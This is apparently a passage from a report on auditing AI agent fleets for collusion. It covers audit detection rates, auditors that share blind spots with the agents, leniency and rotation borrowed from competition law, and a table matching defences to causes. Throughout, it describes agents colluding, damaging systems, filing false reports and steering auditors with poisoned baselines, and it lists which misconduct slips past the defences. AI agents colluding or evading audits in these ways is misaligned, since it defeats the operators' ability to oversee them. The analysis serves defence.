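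Real audits are less reliable. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a task on which an agent did damage in only 4 of 32 runs, so an audit of a single run would usually miss the problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an audit's success as the product of the chance of catching a fault, the chance of reporting it, and a factor for evidence quality. It assumes a 60% chance of reporting for the least independent auditors to which it gives any credit. The table shows how such weaknesses increase the amount of auditing needed.

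| Chance that auditing a misbehaving agent exposes it | Audits needed for 95% detection when 5% misbehave |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 30% (auditors catch half the cases and report 60% of those) | 199 |
| 12.5% (one run examined, damage in 4 runs out of 32) | 478 |

The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 32 runs. The true rate of damage could be anywhere from 3.5% to 29%, so the number of audits required could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,700.

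More audits do not help if they all miss the same faults, which may happen when an AI auditor is built on the same model as the agents. If there is a 20% chance that the auditor cannot recognise this kind of misconduct at all, no number of audits can raise the chance of detection above 80%. Each finding also needs a second check, because if auditors wrongly report 1% of honest agents, 59 audits have about a 43% chance of producing at least one false report.

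Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as those triggered by alarms, so that agents cannot predict when they will be audited. Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs when failures are rare. But warning signs that come from a poisoned baseline will steer auditors away from the colluders, so the operator should select agents at random for a fixed number of audits.

### Tools from competition law

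Idowu and colleagues draw on methods that authorities use against cartels, including penalties, leniency for members who confess, audits, changes to market rules, and rotation of staff. Their paper is conceptual and does not test how well these methods work on AI agents.

A leniency policy would spare the first agent to report a scheme from punishment. This gives each member a reason to report before the others, which could expose collusion that outsiders cannot see. But agents may file false reports, and an agent that has copied a habit or followed a planted instruction may not recognise its behaviour as collusion. Since agents can easily change identity, penalties have to fall on whoever runs them.

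Rotation would break up colluding groups by changing agents' partners or model versions. It would also weaken defences that compare an agent with its own history, because each change of version makes that history less useful as a baseline.

The hardest judgement is whether coordination is harmful. Agents that divide up a customer's request are coordinating, and penalising them for it would make the fleet less useful. Idowu and colleagues doubt that one universal threshold can separate good cooperation from bad, and suggest domain-specific standards. The operator of an agent fleet could write down which agents may share data, and for what purpose.

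Another proposal is to replay a case with some communication removed. If the agents stop acting alike, their communication probably mattered. If they still act alike, a shared model or input is more likely, although colluders that had already agreed on a plan would also keep acting alike. The replay can help identify the cause, but the operator still has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

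### Matching defences to causes

The four ways a norm can move call for different combinations of these defences.

| How the norm moves | Most useful defences | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One party runs many identities | Signed membership; weighting by operator | An attacker who sets up several operators |
| Separate agents collude | Random audits; control agents; similarity tests; robust estimates if colluders are few | Misconduct that auditors do not recognise |
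| A habit spreads from agent to agent | Control agents with no contact with the fleet; random audits; alarms on the group's movement | A slow spread of behaviour that no rule forbids |
| A shared model, update or input changes | Signed change records; staged release; private tests with known bad examples; some controls on the old version; checks on shared inputs | A fault that the old version also has, or that the tests do not cover |
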